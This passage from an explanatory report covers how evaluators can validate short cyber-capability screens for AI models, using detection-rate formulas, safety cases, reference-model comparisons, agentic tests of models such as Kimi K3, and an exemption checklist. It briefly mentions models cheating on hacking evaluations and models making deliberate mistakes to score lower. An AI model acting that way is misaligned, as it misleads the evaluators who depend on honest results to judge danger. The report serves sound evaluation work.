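A single figure for sensitivity can mislead even when the sample is large. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) explains why with a formal model. It places danger on one scale and assumes that tests can be sorted by the level of danger they detect. The result of an evaluation is the highest level that any test detects. In this formal model, tests can miss an ability, but they never detect one that the AI model doesn't have.

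At each level *u* on the scale, the tests have a detection rate *r*(*u*), which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests. If the danger level is *y*\* and the model's true level is *y*, then:

chance of missing the model = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

When the detection rate is a constant *k*, this becomes *e*^(−*k* × distance above the danger level). It shrinks as the distance grows because the tests have more chances to detect the model.

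Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger level at 5. When a model reaches level 10, the weaker of their two sets of tests has just under a 10% chance of having missed that it crossed the danger level, which fits a rate of about 0.5. They then reduce the rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had lacked the money to build harder tests. The chance of a miss rises to about 40%, since *e*^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.41. If the danger level is in the badly tested region, the chance of a miss is over 80%.

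The formula turns the spectrum effect from medicine into something an evaluator can calculate. The table shows sensitivity at two constant detection rates.

| Distance above the danger level | Sensitivity at a rate of 0.5 | Sensitivity at a rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |

If all the dangerous models in a study were five units above the danger level, the study would report a sensitivity of 92% for the weaker tests. An evaluator who relied on that figure to exempt models one unit above the danger level would miss 61% of them. A validation study therefore has to report how far above the danger level its dangerous models were, and it has to include many that were only just above it.

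The same formula gives a safety margin. To have a 95% chance of catching a model that has just reached the danger level, the evaluator has to set the cutoff about 3 ÷ *k* units below that level. That is 1.5 units at a rate of 2, but six units at a rate of 0.5. Six units is more than the whole safe part of the scale in this example, so a margin can't make up for a test that weak. A saturated question set behaves like the badly tested region.

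Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current models and tests of more severe dangers, so that evaluators can see a model approaching the danger threshold as well as crossing it. They also say that real detection rates are hard to infer, having found no straightforward way to derive them from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Their assumption that tests never overstate danger is doubtful for hacking, given how often AISI finds models cheating. Their formal model can therefore guide what a study should measure, but it doesn't supply the detection rates.

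### Arguing that a failed task is a prerequisite

If there are too few dangerous models to count, an evaluator might argue that the attack requires an ability this model lacks. Such an argument, if sound, wouldn't need 59 positives. Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, explain how to build this kind of argument in their template for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

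The argument goes from the general to the specific:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm, such as helping a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security worker could. If the model can't manage the easiest, it probably can't manage harder ones.
2. The developer picks tasks that stand in for that ability, and shows that a model which fails them could not give that help.
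3. The developer shows that the model failed them despite a proper effort to make it succeed.

They also list ways each step could fail. In the second step, a developer eager to release a model might choose tasks the model is bad at. The pass mark is also hard to set. It should reflect how people of different skill levels perform without the model, but volunteers in an experiment may not behave like attackers.

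Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag challenges as their stand-in tasks. A question set would be a poor replacement, since an agent can look up much of what it tests. Basic practical abilities are better candidates, because a model that can't run a command, read the error message and try again will not get through a corporate network unaided. That inability may not last, though, as Cyber-Zero training showed with the smaller SWE-agent-LM model. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to show that nobody could cheaply add the missing ability.

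The template treats each claim as either true or false, and its creators suggest adding probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 99% certain, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is wrong. Suppose the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the argument was made, and that a failed argument leaves that chance unchanged. The remaining risk is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. This is 25 times the limit of one in 10,000 in the earlier example, but it would be acceptable if a miss cost $5 million instead of $500 million.

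### Comparing the model with one that took the full test

An evaluator can also compare the model with a fully tested reference model, as the EU's Code of Practice allows, but the two models need comparable results on a test closely related to hacking. Government evaluators already make such comparisons. CAISI, for example, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

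That judgement rests on a set of evaluations, and a single test can give a different result. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" when AISI tested it with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 with the same token limit. The tests were months apart and may have used different agent software, so the five-step gap is only suggestive. Still, models rated "similar" overall can differ at one kind of attack, in either direction. If a reference model is weak at attacking networks and a new one is strong, an average over many tasks might not reveal it.

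This route suits models that trail the leaders, because suitable reference models exist for them. AISI matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to closed models released four to seven months earlier. This route is no use for a model that may be the strongest yet.

### A short agentic test in place of none

The remaining option is to give low-scoring models a small hands-on test instead of exempting them. The official evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how quickly this can be done. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due.

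Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on it. Its overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark, the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, while other models' ratings drew on many more tasks and more kinds of hacking. CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. If each task were pass or fail, the margin of error on 32% would be about 14 points either way with 41 tasks, and under five with 400.

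A shorter test can still be useful even if its interval is wide. It leaves more models undecided, and those models need the full test, but it doesn't have to increase the number of dangerous models that are cleared.

Choosing the wrong subject for the test is a bigger risk. In ExploitBench, the most severe outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 did this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. But when the institutes ran "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks unaided once it had initial access. An evaluator who had run only ExploitBench would have missed this and could have taken the score as good evidence that the model can't carry out a serious attack.

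Cutting the number of attempts would have been nearly as bad. If the institutes had run only three of those ten attempts, chosen at random, they would have had a 70% chance of missing the successful one. Counting partial progress helps, because Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, which would have been a warning even without a complete attack. A short test should therefore cover at least two kinds of hacking and record the steps reached as well as the final result.

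The $5,000 test would need validation too, but its task is much closer to the danger than a quiz is. Used after the question set, it also screens models a second time in a different way. In the invented example with a 60% cut-off, giving this test to all 46 exempted models would cost $230,000, compared with $2.3 million for full tests.

### A checklist for an exemption

An evaluator can ask these questions about the study behind a cut-off. If any answer is no, the cut-off shouldn't exempt anything yet.

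- Did the researchers publish the danger level, the cut-off and the acceptable miss rate before testing?
- Does the danger level specify a countable result, the number of attempts, the token budget and the agent software?
- Does the acceptable miss rate follow from the cost of the agentic test and the damage from a missed model?
- Did the researchers check the cut-off on different model families from the ones they used to choose it?
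- Counting each family once, were there enough dangerous models? With no misses, that means 59 for a sensitivity of 95%, 299 for 99% and about 3,000 for 99.9%.
- Were some of them only just over the danger level, and had some gained their skill from hands-on training?
- Did every exempted model, or a random sample, take the agentic test? If it was a sample, does the claimed sensitivity come from the bottom of the range?

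If the study passes, the evaluator can turn to the model:

- Is its score the best of several serious attempts, without refusals and with reasoning switched on?
- Has someone read a sample of its answers to rule out refusals, formatting faults and deliberate mistakes?
- Does it resemble the models in the study in size, training and release date, and is the cut-off still in date?
- If its weights will be public, does the safety margin allow for further training and better agent software?
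- Can the evaluator still select it for a random audit?

If the validation study fails and the evaluator lacks the resources for the full agentic test, the model should take a short agentic test instead. The evaluator should clear the model only if the upper end of its estimated ability range is below the danger level in every kind of hacking tested.
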